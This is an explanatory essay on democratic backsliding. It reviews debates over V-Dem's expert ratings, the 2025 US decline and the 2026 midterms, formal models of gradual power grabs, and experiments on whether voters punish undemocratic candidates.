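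In a commentary added to the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call some of its conclusions overstated. They prefer to give every country equal weight, and on that basis the world average of the Liberal Democracy Index fell only from 0.374 to 0.372 in 2025. In 175 of 179 countries, the change that year was not statistically significant. This is compatible with 44 countries being in decline, because most of those declines began in earlier years.

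### Have the experts become gloomier?

Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked for democratic decline in facts that need little interpretation, such as how often governments lose elections. They found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. They consider two explanations for why experts' ratings do show a decline. The experts may have become biased, or leaders may have turned to subtler tactics that such facts don't capture.

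V-Dem's model can correct for one expert who is stricter than the others, but it has much more trouble correcting for a change of mood that affects all of them at once. If every expert reads alarming news about democracy and starts marking countries down, their answers will still agree, so the range around the score will stay narrow even if they are all wrong in the same direction.

Critics replied that the countable facts cover too little. Edgell, Medzihorsky and other V-Dem researchers argued in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that assessments of backsliding depend heavily on how one defines and measures democracy. Freedom House, an American organization that also rates countries, made a similar point in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*. Little and Meng had counted lethal attacks on journalists, for example, but a government can silence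 newspapers without killing anyone, as Orbán's did.

*Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, by Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, tested for bias more directly. It used easily observed facts to predict countries' scores from V-Dem, Freedom House and a third project, Polity. The predicted scores also declined in recent years, but the decline started later and was smaller than in some of the original ratings. This suggests that the worldwide decline is real but modest, and that some raters may have exaggerated it.

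In their reply to critics, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng point out that nobody disputes their central finding, that electoral competition has not declined. V-Dem's own data support this. According to its principal investigators' commentary, the average quality of elections has barely changed in countries that still hold them. The decline V-Dem reports began in freedom of expression and association, which are much harder to count.

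Hungary illustrates the difference between counting election results and relying on expert ratings. Orbán won three elections in a row as the incumbent, as a popular government in a healthy democracy might, and then lost. A count of incumbents' defeats would treat that loss as evidence of democracy and leave out the captured media council and the rewritten election law. Experts can take these into account, but they have to judge how much each one matters.

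A third option is event data, which are dated records of individual acts such as a dismissal or a protest. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) recommends them for following a single country closely, but warns that they are hard to add up when comparing countries.

Little and Meng's second explanation, subtler tactics, fits the shift away from election-day fraud that Bermeo describes. But it could explain away almost any lack of evidence, so it needs separate proof that the subtle tactics exist and work. The case histories supply that proof for only a few countries.

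### What V-Dem recorded in the United States

In 2025, the first year of Donald Trump's second term, the US score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell 24 percent, from 0.75 to 0.57, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st place. Nord and colleagues call the speed of this decline unprecedented in modern history. By their comparison, a similar decline took more than four years under Orbán and about a decade under Erdoğan.

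The legislature's score as a check on the president fell most, from 0.86 to 0.61. Experts now considered Congress unlikely to investigate illegal or unethical conduct by the executive. The courts' score fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84. Freedom of expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73, after the president sued newspapers and the White House began choosing which reporters could cover him.

The scores for the conduct of US elections did not change in the 2025 index because V-Dem's experts answer most of those questions only in election years, so the index reused the 2024 scores. The Electoral Democracy Index still fell from 0.84 to 0.74, mostly because of lower scores for freedom of expression. By the formula above, weaker checks on the executive and weaker civil liberties alone would have lowered the US score on the Liberal Democracy Index to about 0.66, which is about half of the actual fall.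 The drop in the electoral index accounts for the rest.

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who regularly survey several hundred colleagues, found a similar drop. The experts' average rating of American democracy, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 67 after the November 2024 election to 55 in February 2025. This only weakly confirms V-Dem's result, because both projects rely on a profession in which few people support Trump, and Little and Meng's worry about shared pessimism applies to both.

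Much of the evidence for a decline doesn't depend on the experts' mood. The president signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. He dismissed the inspectors general, who look for waste and misconduct, at about 17 agencies. By August 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, had found three cases in which the administration illegally withheld approved funds. These facts strongly suggest that the decline was real, but they don't show whether the rating should have dropped by 0.18 or, say, 0.10.

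Carrier and Carothers (2025), in *U.S. Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, compared Trump's first seven months with backsliding in Brazil, Ecuador, El Salvador, Hungary, India, Poland and Turkey. They agree with V-Dem that he moved unusually fast, but judge the damage less severe than in most of those countries because he had not changed institutions as deeply. Trump mostly attacked judges' legitimacy, whereas Orbán and Kaczyński replaced judges. He also used federal funding to put pressure on universities and civic groups, which is more effective in the United States than in most countries.

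Fast and shallow damage may be easier to repair. A new president can cancel an executive order on his first day, whereas Orbán's cardinal laws needed a two-thirds majority to change. But a successor can't quickly replace the experience of the more than 300,000 federal employees who left the government in 2025.

### The argument from lawful authority

The administration's defenders say that much of what V-Dem counts as decline is the president using powers the constitution gives him. They rely on the unitary executive theory, which holds that because Article II gives "the executive Power" to a president, he must be able to direct and dismiss everyone who exercises it. On this view, a commissioner whom the president can't dismiss answers to no one the voters elected, so removing that commissioner makes the government more democratic.

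Nord and colleagues' description of this doctrine as fringe is out of date. In 2020 the Supreme Court relied on much the same reading of Article II when it ruled that a president could dismiss the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. Carrier and Carothers more carefully describe such theories as having once been on the fringe, and note that presidents of both parties have been gaining power for some time.

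But the theory covers only the president's control over his own branch. It doesn't entitle him to withhold money that Congress has told him to spend, or to punish law firms for representing his opponents. Four federal judges ruled his orders against such firms unconstitutional. It also doesn't let him set the rules for elections, which the Constitution leaves to the states and Congress. Courts blocked much of his March 2025 order on voting, which required proof of citizenship from people registering.

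The Supreme Court has ruled both ways:

| Date | Issue | Result | Favoured the president? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Dismissed members of two independent employment boards | They stayed out of office while their lawsuits continued | Yes |
| May 2025 | Deporting Venezuelans under a wartime law of 1798 | Blocked, because they had too little time to challenge it | No |
| June 2025 | Single judges blocking a policy nationwide | Judges may generally protect only the people who sue | Yes |
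| September 2025 | $4 billion in foreign aid approved by Congress | Government could withhold it for the time being | Yes |
| December 2025 | Sending the National Guard to the Chicago area | Refused | No |
| February 2026 | Tariffs imposed under an emergency-powers law | Unlawful | No |

Trump appointed three of the Supreme Court's nine justices and can't remove any of them, so the court is not captured in the sense that Hungary's was. Its rulings for him are evidence that some of his acts were lawful. But several were provisional orders that let a policy continue while the case went on. The cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because the government's lawyers choose which defeats to appeal and can leave out those they are least likely to win.

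Winning in court is of limited use if the government doesn't comply. Carrier and Carothers cite a July 2025 analysis of more than 160 lawsuits in which a judge had ruled against the administration on substance. The administration was accused of flouting the court in a third of them. Some of these accusations may be wrong, and officials often delayed compliance or read an order narrowly instead of openly refusing to obey. After the tariff ruling, Trump called the justices "fools" and got around the ruling's effect, while still complying with it, by imposing a new 10 percent tariff under a different law.

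The lawful-authority defence therefore works for some of the dismissals but not for much of the rest. Even where it works, it doesn't settle whether democracy declined, because V-Dem measures how strongly other institutions constrain the president, and a court can lawfully remove a constraint.

### The midterm elections

Staffan Lindberg, who led the V-Dem Institute until 2025, called the November 2026 midterms a "critical test" in the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies*. There was reason to doubt that they would be fair. CIVICUS's *USA* (2026), published the day before the vote by an international alliance of civic groups, describes aggressive redistricting after the Voting Rights Act was weakened, threats against election workers, and federal collection of voter data. The United States had invited no international observers. *Election 2026* (2026),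 a tracker by the newsletter America 2.0, reports that the Justice Department asked courts in October to hold back results in Alaska and Los Angeles County, and that courts had so far blocked most federal steps on voting.

The president's party lost heavily in the 2026 midterms. Before the vote, Republicans held the Senate by 53 seats to 47 and the House by 218 to 212, according to Financial Express' *US Midterms 2026* (2026). Five days after the vote, with some races still undecided, CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates* (2026) estimated that Democrats would hold at least 54 Senate seats and around 256 House seats. Trump said on election night that he would accept the results, according to Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. He later went back on that, but many Republican leaders and losing candidates had already conceded.

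In Pew Research Center's *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (2026), 83 percent of voters thought officials had run the elections well, including 63 percent of those who had backed Republican House candidates. Such surveys are weak evidence of fairness, because people trust elections more when their side wins. Pollsters at the University of California, San Diego, found that the share of Democrats who considered the midterms free and fair rose from 55 percent beforehand to 93 percent afterwards, while among Republicans it fell from 55 to 46. Los Angeles Times' *Election trust rebounds as two-thirds of Americans say midterms 'free and fair'* (2026) cites better evidence from one of the pollsters, Thad Kousser, that Democrats' fears of federal agents seizing ballots or appearing at polling places did not come true.

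American democracy passed by Little and Meng's kind of measure, because the governing party lost and will have to give up both chambers. But the result doesn't prove that the contest was even, since a large lead can overcome an uneven contest, as it did in Hungary seven months earlier. It also didn't test whether Trump would leave office, because he was not on the ballot. Democrats are far short of the two-thirds they would need to override his vetoes or to convict him in an impeachment trial.

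V-Dem's experts will score these elections in the ratings for 2026, which are due next year. The ratings for 2027 may be more revealing, because the new Congress takes office that January and Democratic leaders have promised investigations. If the legislature's score then recovers quickly, the sharp drop in 2025 mostly reflected Republicans' unwillingness to challenge their own president. If officials ignore subpoenas and the president keeps withholding money that Congress has approved, party loyalty doesn't fully explain the drop. The 2025 score is consistent with either outcome. Ratings can show which checks weakened and when, but while the process is still under way they can't show whether those checks will work again under different people.

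## Formal models of why gradual power grabs are hard to stop

Voting out an elected leader is much easier than fighting a military coup, yet *When Polarization Trumps Civic Virtue* (Svolik 2017) counts 38 democratic breakdowns brought about by incumbents between 2000 and 2015, and 13 by coups. Four formal models suggest different reasons why citizens don't stop these incumbents. Citizens may fail to act together, like the leader's policies, wait until their votes can no longer remove him, or want the checks on his power gone.

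### Acting together

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem. The players are a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler first decides whether to violate the rights of one or both groups. The groups then decide simultaneously whether to challenge him. He can stay in power with the support of one group, so a challenge works only if both join it.

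Some invented numbers show what each group has to weigh. Suppose a violation costs each group 3 and a challenge costs 1. If both groups challenge, the violation fails and each pays only 1. A group that challenges alone pays 4, and a group that stays quiet loses 3. It should therefore challenge if

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the other group will join, L is the loss from the violation and c is the cost of challenging. Here p must be more than one third. If each group expects the other to resist, both do, and the ruler has no reason to try. If each expects the other to stay quiet, both do, and he gets away with it. Weingast calls limits on a ruler self-enforcing when it is in the ruler's own interest to respect them.

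Small steps help the ruler in this model because they reduce L. If he divides the loss of 3 into four steps of 0.75, each step takes less from a group than the 1 it would give up by challenging him, so it has no reason to challenge any single step even if it is certain the other group will join. Ambiguous steps also help him because they reduce p, since a group can't count on the other to join if the other may not see a violation. He can also harm one group at a time, which gives the other no immediate reason to take part.

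A clear law can raise p, because everyone knows that everyone else knows it. Dragu and Polborn (2021) extend this idea to officials, who are more likely to refuse an illegal order if they expect their colleagues to refuse it too. The court rulings in Colombia and Senegal may have worked this way. The legal form of Hitler's takeover in Germany in 1933 had the opposite effect, because it gave judges and civil servants no violation they could all recognize.

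### Forgiving one's own side

In Svolik's model, voters don't need to coordinate, and all of them dislike cheating. The players are an incumbent, a challenger and many voters. The candidates announce their policies, and the incumbent also decides how much to manipulate the election. Public opinion then shifts by an amount neither candidate could predict, and people vote.

Every voter has a position x on a scale from left to right. The incumbent stands at A and the challenger at B, and a voter's dissatisfaction with a candidate's policy is the square of the distance between them. The voter tolerates manipulation if

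(x − B)² − (x − A)² > g × m²

The left side is how much more the voter likes the incumbent's policy. On the right, m is the lead the incumbent gains by manipulation, and g is how much voters care about fair elections.

Suppose the scale runs from −0.5 to 0.5, with the incumbent at 0.25 and the challenger at −0.25. The left side then equals x. Let g be 4 and m be 0.2, so manipulation adds 10 points to the incumbent's vote share and takes 10 from the challenger's. The right side is 4 × 0.04, or 0.16. A moderate at 0.1 therefore leaves the incumbent, while a strong supporter at 0.5 stays.

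The table compares an electorate spread evenly along the scale with one in which 30 percent of voters sit at each end. It leaves out the unpredictable shift in opinion.

| | Evenly spread electorate | Polarized electorate |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the incumbent's policy | 50% | 50% |
| Leave him because he manipulates | −16 points | −6.4 points |
| Gained by manipulation | +10 points | +10 points |
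| Final share | 44% | 53.6% |

Voters in both electorates care equally about fair elections, but manipulation makes the incumbent lose in the less polarized electorate and keeps him in office in the more polarized one, where fewer voters are close enough to the middle to switch.

Smaller amounts of manipulation benefit the incumbent even in the evenly spread electorate. If m is only 0.05, he gains 2.5 points and loses 1, because the penalty grows with the square of m. This suggests a reason to proceed gradually, although Svolik's model covers only one election. If voters looked only at the latest of four such steps, the incumbent would lose 1 point instead of 16 and keep the full gain of 10. But if they remembered all four, dividing the manipulation into steps would not help him.

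Centrist voters can prevent manipulation altogether. A voter exactly halfway between the candidates has no policy reason to prefer either, so even slight manipulation leads that voter to choose the challenger. With the numbers above, if just over 3 percent of voters are in this position, no level of manipulation is worth the risk for the leader. The result depends on these voters being exactly in the middle, which real voters seldom are, but it shows why a leader might want to leave no voters undecided.

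### When a vote no longer removes the incumbent

Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, ask how people can fail to react in time to a series of steps that ends badly for them. In their model, voters value democracy only because it lets them replace a politician when a better one comes along.

In the model set out in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024), each period brings a challenger whose views are either close to the voters' or extreme. The incumbent decides whether to tilt the rules further in his favour, and the voters decide whether to keep supporting him. If they don't, he may stay in office anyway. The probability of this starts at zero, can rise with each tilt and never falls while he remains in power.

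Suppose the incumbent tilts the rules once before each election, and each tilt cuts by 30 percent the chance that a hostile vote will remove him. The last two columns assume that voters turn against him at the election in that row and oppose him at every later one.

| Election | Chance that this vote removes him | Chance of removal within three elections | Chance that he is never removed |
|---|---|---|---|
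| First | 70% | 90% | 4% |
| Second | 49% | 75% | 14% |
| Third | 34% | 58% | 28% |
| Fourth | 24% | 44% | 42% |
| Fifth | 17% | 33% | 55% |

Voters who turn against the incumbent at the first election will almost certainly remove him. If they wait until the fifth, he will probably stay for good, although they still have some chance of removing him at every election. The point of no return is therefore a matter of probability, and nobody would notice passing it. In the model itself, the advantage he gains each time he tilts the playing field is random, so the progression is less regular than in this example.

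Voters may put off removing an incumbent they know is tilting the rules because the challenger is worse. Suppose voters' preferred policy is 0, the incumbent's is 0.2 and an extreme challenger's is −1. If voters' loss is the squared distance from their preferred policy, they lose 0.04 per period under the incumbent and 1 under the challenger. Replacing the incumbent now would therefore increase their loss by 0.96. Even a perfect politician later would improve on the incumbent by only 0.04 per period, so it would take 24 such periods to make up for it.

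If the incumbent stands at 0.9 instead, voters lose 0.81 under him and have much more reason to risk electing the challenger. He expects them to vote against him whoever runs, so his only chance of staying in office is to tilt the rules. In an earlier version of the paper, Luo and Przeworski call the popular leader's route "populism" and the unpopular leader's "polarization". Democracy is safe only when opposing politicians are neither very attractive nor very unattractive, and even then voters have to let the more appealing incumbents gain some security in office.

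### Choosing to remove the checks

*Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2011) starts from referendums in which voters gave presidents more power. Hugo Chávez's constitution won 72 percent of the vote in Venezuela in 1999, Rafael Correa's won 64 percent in Ecuador in 2008, and Evo Morales's won 61 percent in Bolivia in 2009.

The players are a poor majority, a rich minority, a president and a legislator. Citizens vote on whether to have checks and balances, then elect the two politicians. Next, everyone learns whether the rich have managed to organize, which happens with probability q. If they have, they can offer bribes. The president then sets taxes and payments to the poor. Under checks and balances, the legislator can stop him from keeping any of the money.

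A president without checks takes what he wants, an amount R, and gives the rest of the tax revenue to the poor. The rich can't profitably bribe him because he already has the outcome he likes best. A president under checks gets nothing, so a bribe is worth a great deal to him and the rich can buy him cheaply. If he cares enough about money, they can divert all the revenue T that would have gone to the poor. The poor therefore prefer to have no checks when

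q × T > R

If tax revenue is 100 and an unchecked president would keep 20, the poor will vote to remove checks once they think the rich have more than a 20 percent chance of buying the president. In the model this is a reasonable choice, and nobody has deceived them.

The evidence for the mechanism is mixed. Acemoglu and his coauthors find that supporters of the three constitutions complained that an oligarchy controlled politics through the legislature. In a 2008 survey of 18 Latin American countries, poorer people were more willing to let the president close congress where the rich seemed to have captured politics. But the presidents in the three cases didn't argue that checks make a leader cheap to bribe.

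The model also ends after one term, so it leaves out the main danger, which is that an unchecked president could use his new powers to stay in office. The poor lose only R under such a president. If voters also considered how hard he would be to remove later, as they do in Luo and Przeworski's model, removing checks would look less attractive. The model also fits Hungary poorly, since Orbán never put his constitution to a referendum.

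### Are small steps always better for the ruler?

Small steps can also weaken courts and legislatures. Grillo and colleagues review a model by William Howell and his coauthors (2023) in which another institution can block a leader's request for more power. The institution accepts a modest request because it might want him to have that power in a future emergency. The leader then asks for more. If the institution refuses, he still keeps the powers it has already granted. Haggard (2021), in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, draws on sixteen cases and similarly argues that piecemeal abuses divide and disorient the opposition.

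But the smallest step is not always the best one for a would-be autocrat. In a model by Monika Nalepa and others, also covered in the review, voters can't tell a leader who only wants bold policies from one who secretly wants to be an autocrat. Both may propose the largest reform that voters will accept, so the size of the step depends on how suspicious voters are. Edoardo Grillo and Carlo Prato suggest a different tactic, in which a leader begins a large attack on democracy and then backs down. Relieved voters reward him for stopping short of what they feared. In 2023, Israel's government replaced a sweeping plan with a narrower law, but mass protests and a general strike are a simpler explanation for that retreat.

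A leader who takes power gradually also has to keep winning elections along the way. If he needs to win four and has a 15 percent chance of losing each, he will succeed only about half the time. Hitler avoided this risk by seizing power in two months. Delay also helped Colombia's opposition collect the evidence that stopped Uribe's referendum. Voters may also remember earlier violations better than the argument for small steps assumes. *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding* (Yeung 2025) found in an experiment with 4,234 Americans that a majority were willing to vote out an incumbent as his violations accumulated.

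A leader also has to consider what his opponents would do with the same powers. Gretchen Helmke and her coauthors (2022) model two parties that take turns in office and can each tilt the rules. Both hold back if each expects the other to retaliate forever, provided that neither can tilt the rules very far and their abilities to do so are similar. Similarity matters because a party that can tilt the rules much further than its rival has little to fear from retaliation. If one party can raise its chance of keeping office to 80 percent and the other only to 60, the stronger party would govern two-thirds of the time even if both cheated. Fidesz was in an even better position after 2010, because no other party was close to having the votes to change the constitution.

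Making citizens readier to protest can encourage power grabs. In a 2021 model by Michael Miller, citizens rely on the opposition to warn them of a power grab, but the opposition would gain office if citizens overthrew the government. The more readily citizens respond, the more reason the opposition has to raise false alarms. An incumbent who expects to face an uprising whatever he does might as well try to seize power. Venezuela's opposition did something similar in 2002, when it tried to overthrow an elected president.

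*How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (Topaz 2026) models citizens who dislike the people raising the alarm. Each person defends institutions, disrupts them, or excuses the disruptors while penalizing anyone who confronts them, and people copy whichever strategy is doing well. Defenders beat disruptors in a direct contest. But once disruption is rare, defending institutions is still a burden, and people who avoid it do better. As they replace the defenders, disruption becomes advantageous again.

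Under some conditions this cycle repeats, and each strategy dominates in turn. If excusing disruption is also advantageous when disruptors are common, the defenders can disappear for good and leave the other two groups to coexist. The model offers one explanation for why so many recovered democracies relapse, but it relies on the untested assumption that the same people excuse their own side's violations and dislike confrontation. Surveys and experiments show that many people do the first and some do the second, but nobody has shown that they are the same people. In simulations of finite populations, the cycle continues only if strategies that die out can return.

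### What the cases support and what Hungary puts in doubt

Weingast's model fits Israel in March 2023 well, because the dismissal of the defence minister was a sudden, unmistakable event that unions and protesters could respond to at once. It also fits the effect that crowded opposition rallies had on Hungarian villagers before the 2026 election. But the model allows for both mass resistance and mass silence and can't predict when a country will move from one to the other, so it is much easier to apply after the fact.

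Svolik's model helps to explain why Péter Magyar, a former member of Fidesz, could beat Orbán. In a version where candidates choose their own platforms, the challenger moves towards the incumbent's position, so voters think less about policy and more about manipulation. A conservative voter gave up less on policy by choosing Magyar than by choosing a socialist. This can't be the whole explanation, because the opposition's candidate in 2022, Péter Márki-Zay, was also a conservative and lost badly. But he led an alliance that included the Socialists, and Magyar did not. The model also leaves out bad economies and scandals, both of which hurt Orbán.

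There are examples of both of Luo and Przeworski's routes. Orbán and the early Erdoğan were popular when they weakened the checks on their power, but when Erdoğan did so after June 2015, he had just lost his majority. Democratic Audit's *When authoritarian leaders start feeling insecure, nobody wins* (2016) reports a related pattern in authoritarian regimes, where backsliding becomes 58 percent more likely after elections in which the opposition gains ground. But a theory that predicts backsliding by both popular and unpopular leaders is hard to refute with examples, so a test would need to check whether leaders in between try it less often.

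The defeat of an incumbent after sixteen years of tilting the rules counts against the idea of a point of no return. *The Anatomy of Backsliding*, a pandemic-era essay from Political Violence at a Glance, judged that Hungary had probably become authoritarian. But a single defeat doesn't refute a model based on probabilities, since the leader in the example above still has a 24 percent chance of falling at the fourth election.

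Hungary is harder to reconcile with how Luo and Przeworski's model represents a leader's advantage, which belongs to the incumbent and grows as he tilts the rules. Orbán's election law favoured whichever party came first, which in 2026 was Tisza. His hold on the media and public money did favour him as the incumbent, but Tisza still won by 14.6 points. The model also combines two ways of surviving a hostile vote: winning through unfair rules and refusing to leave. Orbán had prepared for the first but did not attempt the second.

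None of the four models estimates how often leaders succeed, and the record suggests that most don't. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) finds that between 1920 and 2019 democracies that went through backsliding survived more often than they broke down, and attributes their survival to economic development and competition between parties. In an ECPS interview, *Prof. Corrales*, the political scientist Javier Corrales argues that even heavily manipulated elections can remove such leaders if the opposition mobilizes and its parties coordinate. Luo and Przeworski's model can't represent this because it treats voters as a single player who never has to organize.

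## Experiments on whether voters punish undemocratic leaders

More than 85 percent of Americans agree that democracy may have problems but is better than any other form of government. Agreeing requires no sacrifice, so it doesn't show what they would do if their own party's candidate broke the rules. Svolik assumes in his model that voters dislike cheating but weigh it against policy. Researchers use candidate-choice experiments to estimate how much weight voters give to cheating.

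In these experiments, respondents choose between two invented candidates whose party, policies and personal details vary at random. Some candidates are also randomly assigned an undemocratic position, so researchers can attribute a difference in average vote share to that position.

### The American study

In September 2018, Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, gave 1,691 American voters 16 choices between candidates for a state legislature. Each profile included one line about the candidate's conduct, which could be neutral, such as sitting on the committee that sets the legislature's schedule, or undemocratic, such as wanting to prosecute journalists or telling the governor to ignore rulings by judges from the other party. The wording was bland, and respondents had to decide for themselves whether a rule had been broken.

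In Graham and Svolik's experiment, taking an undemocratic position cut a candidate's average vote share by 11.7 points, from 50 percent to 38.3 percent. But random assignment produced many contests that rarely happen in real life, such as a Republican running to the left of a Democrat. When Graham and Svolik kept only contests between a Republican and a Democrat in which the Republican was to the right on both economic and social policy, the loss shrank to 3.5 points. Scoggins (2022) makes a similar criticism of the wider literature in *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline?*. The pooled experiments show that respondents reliably punish undemocratic behaviour, but the average hides an important subset of contests.

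Party loyalty was one reason the punishment was small. In contests between the parties, 63.1 percent of respondents chose their own party's candidate when both candidates respected democratic rules, and 54.8 percent did when their party's candidate violated them. About 13 percent of the people who would otherwise have voted for their own party's candidate switched, compared with 34 percent of those who would otherwise have voted for the other party's candidate when that candidate was undemocratic. Democrats and Republicans were about equally lenient towards their own side. *Partisan or Principled?* (2025), which reports two experiments with 2,352 people, also found leniency in both parties, though not always to the same degree.

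The size of the penalty also depended on voters' policy preferences. An undemocratic candidate lost 12.9 points among voters who saw little policy difference between the two candidates. Among those who strongly preferred one candidate's policies, the loss was 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero in this sample.

Candidates who wanted to prosecute journalists lost 16.1 points, while those who supported rule by executive order lost only 10.5. Candidates who cheated on their taxes or had several affairs lost more than those who took the undemocratic positions. The smaller penalty for supporting rule by executive order is the most worrying result for a study of aggrandizement, because leaders often expand their power by bypassing the legislature.

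### Two checks against real elections

On the eve of a special election for Montana's only House seat in May 2017, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter from The Guardian. Most of Montana's registered voters vote by absentee ballot, and officials had already received more than nine in ten of those ballots. Absentee voters therefore couldn't react to the assault, but election-day voters could.

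Graham and Svolik compared how the two groups' votes had changed since November 2016 in 87 precincts. The assault reduced Gianforte's vote share among election-day voters by 3.6 points, mostly in politically moderate precincts. Voters in heavily Republican precincts hardly punished him, and he won the seat. Some of the voters he lost may have objected to the violence rather than to an attack on the free press, so the effect of violating democratic principles alone could be smaller.

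Svolik (2023), in *Voting Against Autocracy*, used the 2019 mayoral election in Istanbul to test whether voters punish undemocratic behavior. After the election board annulled the AKP's narrow defeat, the same main candidates faced the same electorate again within three months. In the rerun, the AKP's share of the two-party vote fell by about 4.6 points. In an experiment soon afterwards, Svolik asked a national sample of Turks to choose between AKP and opposition candidates. When the AKP candidate proposed firing government employees who had not voted for the party, his share fell by 23 points.

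| Test | Loss in vote share |
|---|---|
| American experiment, all contests | 11.7 points |
| American experiment, realistic contests | 3.5 points |
| Montana, election-day voters | 3.6 points |
| Turkish experiment | 23.2 points |
| Istanbul, repeat election | 4.6 points |

The Turkish experiment probably overstates how many people would defect in a real election, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the violations were different and people who still supported the AKP in March 2019 had already put up with years of earlier violations.

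Disapproval was much more common than defection. Surveys of 6,247 Istanbul residents shortly before the repeat election found that 27 percent of the AKP's March voters disliked the annulment. Only about 7 percent of its March voters planned to switch to the opposition, and about 5 percent to stay home. The opposition gained more from people who had not voted in March than from AKP voters who switched. An experiment that counts only switching would miss these new voters. In the Turkish experiment, though, the violation raised abstention, because about half of those who left the AKP candidate would not vote for his opponent.

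If a candidate loses about four points for undemocratic behavior and those votes go to the rival, the margin between them changes by eight points. Graham and Svolik estimate that a loss of realistic size could have decided only about 5 percent of US House districts in 2016. National elections are often closer than most House races, so even a modest penalty can matter when a country is evenly divided. Erdoğan, for example, won Turkey's 2023 presidential runoff by 4.4 points.

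### Replications outside the United States

Experiments in other countries mostly find the same reluctance to abandon a preferred party. The University of Oxford's *Identity, partisanship, polarization* describes a study of 10,001 people in Estonia, Germany, Poland, Serbia, Spain, Sweden and Ukraine, in which voters gave priority to policy. In the study's report, the Friedrich Ebert Foundation's *Identity, Partisanship, Polarization*, the researchers suggest that voters expect a party to restrain a candidate who makes an undemocratic proposal, so they feel free to vote for his other policies. If they are right, voters rely on a safeguard that fails when the party leader breaks the rules, as in Hungary and Turkey.

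The political scientist Kristian Frederiksen combined five experiments with 13,922 respondents in ten countries, including Brazil, India and Poland. Younger people were more forgiving of undemocratic actions, according to PsyPost's *Younger voters less likely to punish politicians for undemocratic actions, study finds*. In Istanbul, by contrast, young voters were the most likely to switch to the opposition.

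Two Polish experiments had different results on whether committed democrats punish their own side. In *The demand side of democratic backsliding*, respondents with a strong liberal understanding of democracy punished undemocratic candidates, including those from their own party. In *Citizens as a democratic safeguard?*, respondents firmly disliked attacks on electoral institutions, but no group changed its vote, not even liberals or moderate partisans. The second experiment followed the sequence of a presidential election, and people may find it harder to drop a candidate they have already chosen than to reject one from the start.

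Recent American work measures reactions short of switching parties. *How Violations of Electoral Integrity Undermine Partisan Attachments* (Aarslew, 2026) reports three experiments in which few partisans would vote against their party over electoral violations, but the violations weakened their attachment to it. In experiments described by the University at Buffalo, most voters would condone their preferred party's candidate seeking foreign help in an election, but a small group would defect. Neither finding contradicts the 2020 study, though Aarslew's suggests that a party can lose some loyalty before it loses votes.

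### When the violations accumulate

A single choice between unfamiliar candidates poorly represents how voters experience a leader who weakens institutions over several years. Yeung therefore had Americans read about six actions by a fictional governor who shared their party and policy views. The actions were three months apart in the story, and after each one participants said whether they would vote to remove him in a recall election. One group read about violations of democratic rules that became more serious, another read about the same violations in reverse order, and a third read about them in a mixed order. A fourth group read about controversial decisions that broke no democratic rules.

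When the governor began with the mildest violation, 30 percent of respondents wanted to recall him at once, and 46 percent had voted to do so by the second action. When he began with the most serious violation, 52 percent wanted to recall him at once. By the sixth action, just over 80 percent had voted against him at least once regardless of the order, so starting with the mildest violation delayed opposition but did not leave him with more permanent supporters.

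These results look more hopeful than Graham and Svolik's, but 60 percent of the fourth group also voted at some point to recall a governor who had merely been controversial, so the violations themselves added about 21 percentage points. Respondents also didn't have to choose an opponent from the other party, which makes punishment much easier. And the governor's actions never weakened the recall procedure, so acting late was as effective as acting early. In Luo and Przeworski's model, and to some extent in Turkey, a leader uses voters' delay to make himself harder to remove.

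### Do voters recognize a violation?

Graham and Svolik think voters knowingly give up democracy for their party or the policies they want. In *Rationalizing Democracy* (2023), Krishnarajan argues that many voters avoid this choice by changing what they regard as democratic. They come to see a politician's conduct as undemocratic when he pursues a policy they dislike, even if he breaks no rule, and they can excuse real violations that serve policies they like. The supplementary materials include a further analysis in 22 countries.

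Graham and Svolik asked their respondents to rate the undemocratic positions one to three weeks before the experiment, and the vast majority recognized them as undemocratic. Using each person's own ratings in the analysis barely changed the results. Turks also recognized undemocratic conduct. On a scale from 0 ("not at all democratic") to 10 ("completely democratic"), they gave an average of 1.3 to a government that fired employees who supported the opposition.

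These ratings don't refute Krishnarajan, because the Turkish questionnaire described the acts as happening "around the world". People may condemn an act in general and still excuse it when their own party does it. But Yeung cites later work by Frederiksen, which found that partisans can recognize undemocratic behaviour by politicians they agree with, and that recognizing it often doesn't change their vote. Each explanation is probably right for some voters. A leader benefits either way, but telling people that a rule has been broken can help only with those who hadn't noticed.

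### Fear of the other side

Voters may also tolerate violations because they expect their opponents to commit them first. In *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, Braley and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,973 Americans and found that partisans were more willing to subvert democratic norms if they thought the other party's supporters were willing to. In two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 people, they told partisans that their opponents were more committed to democracy than the partisans had believed. Participants then became more committed themselves and less willing to vote for candidates who broke democratic norms.

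Voters with this motive may think they are protecting democracy, unlike voters who put policy ahead of it. The motive also gives a leader a reason to accuse the opposition of plotting against the constitution. The accusation is easier to believe when the opposition has tried to overthrow him, as in Venezuela in 2002.

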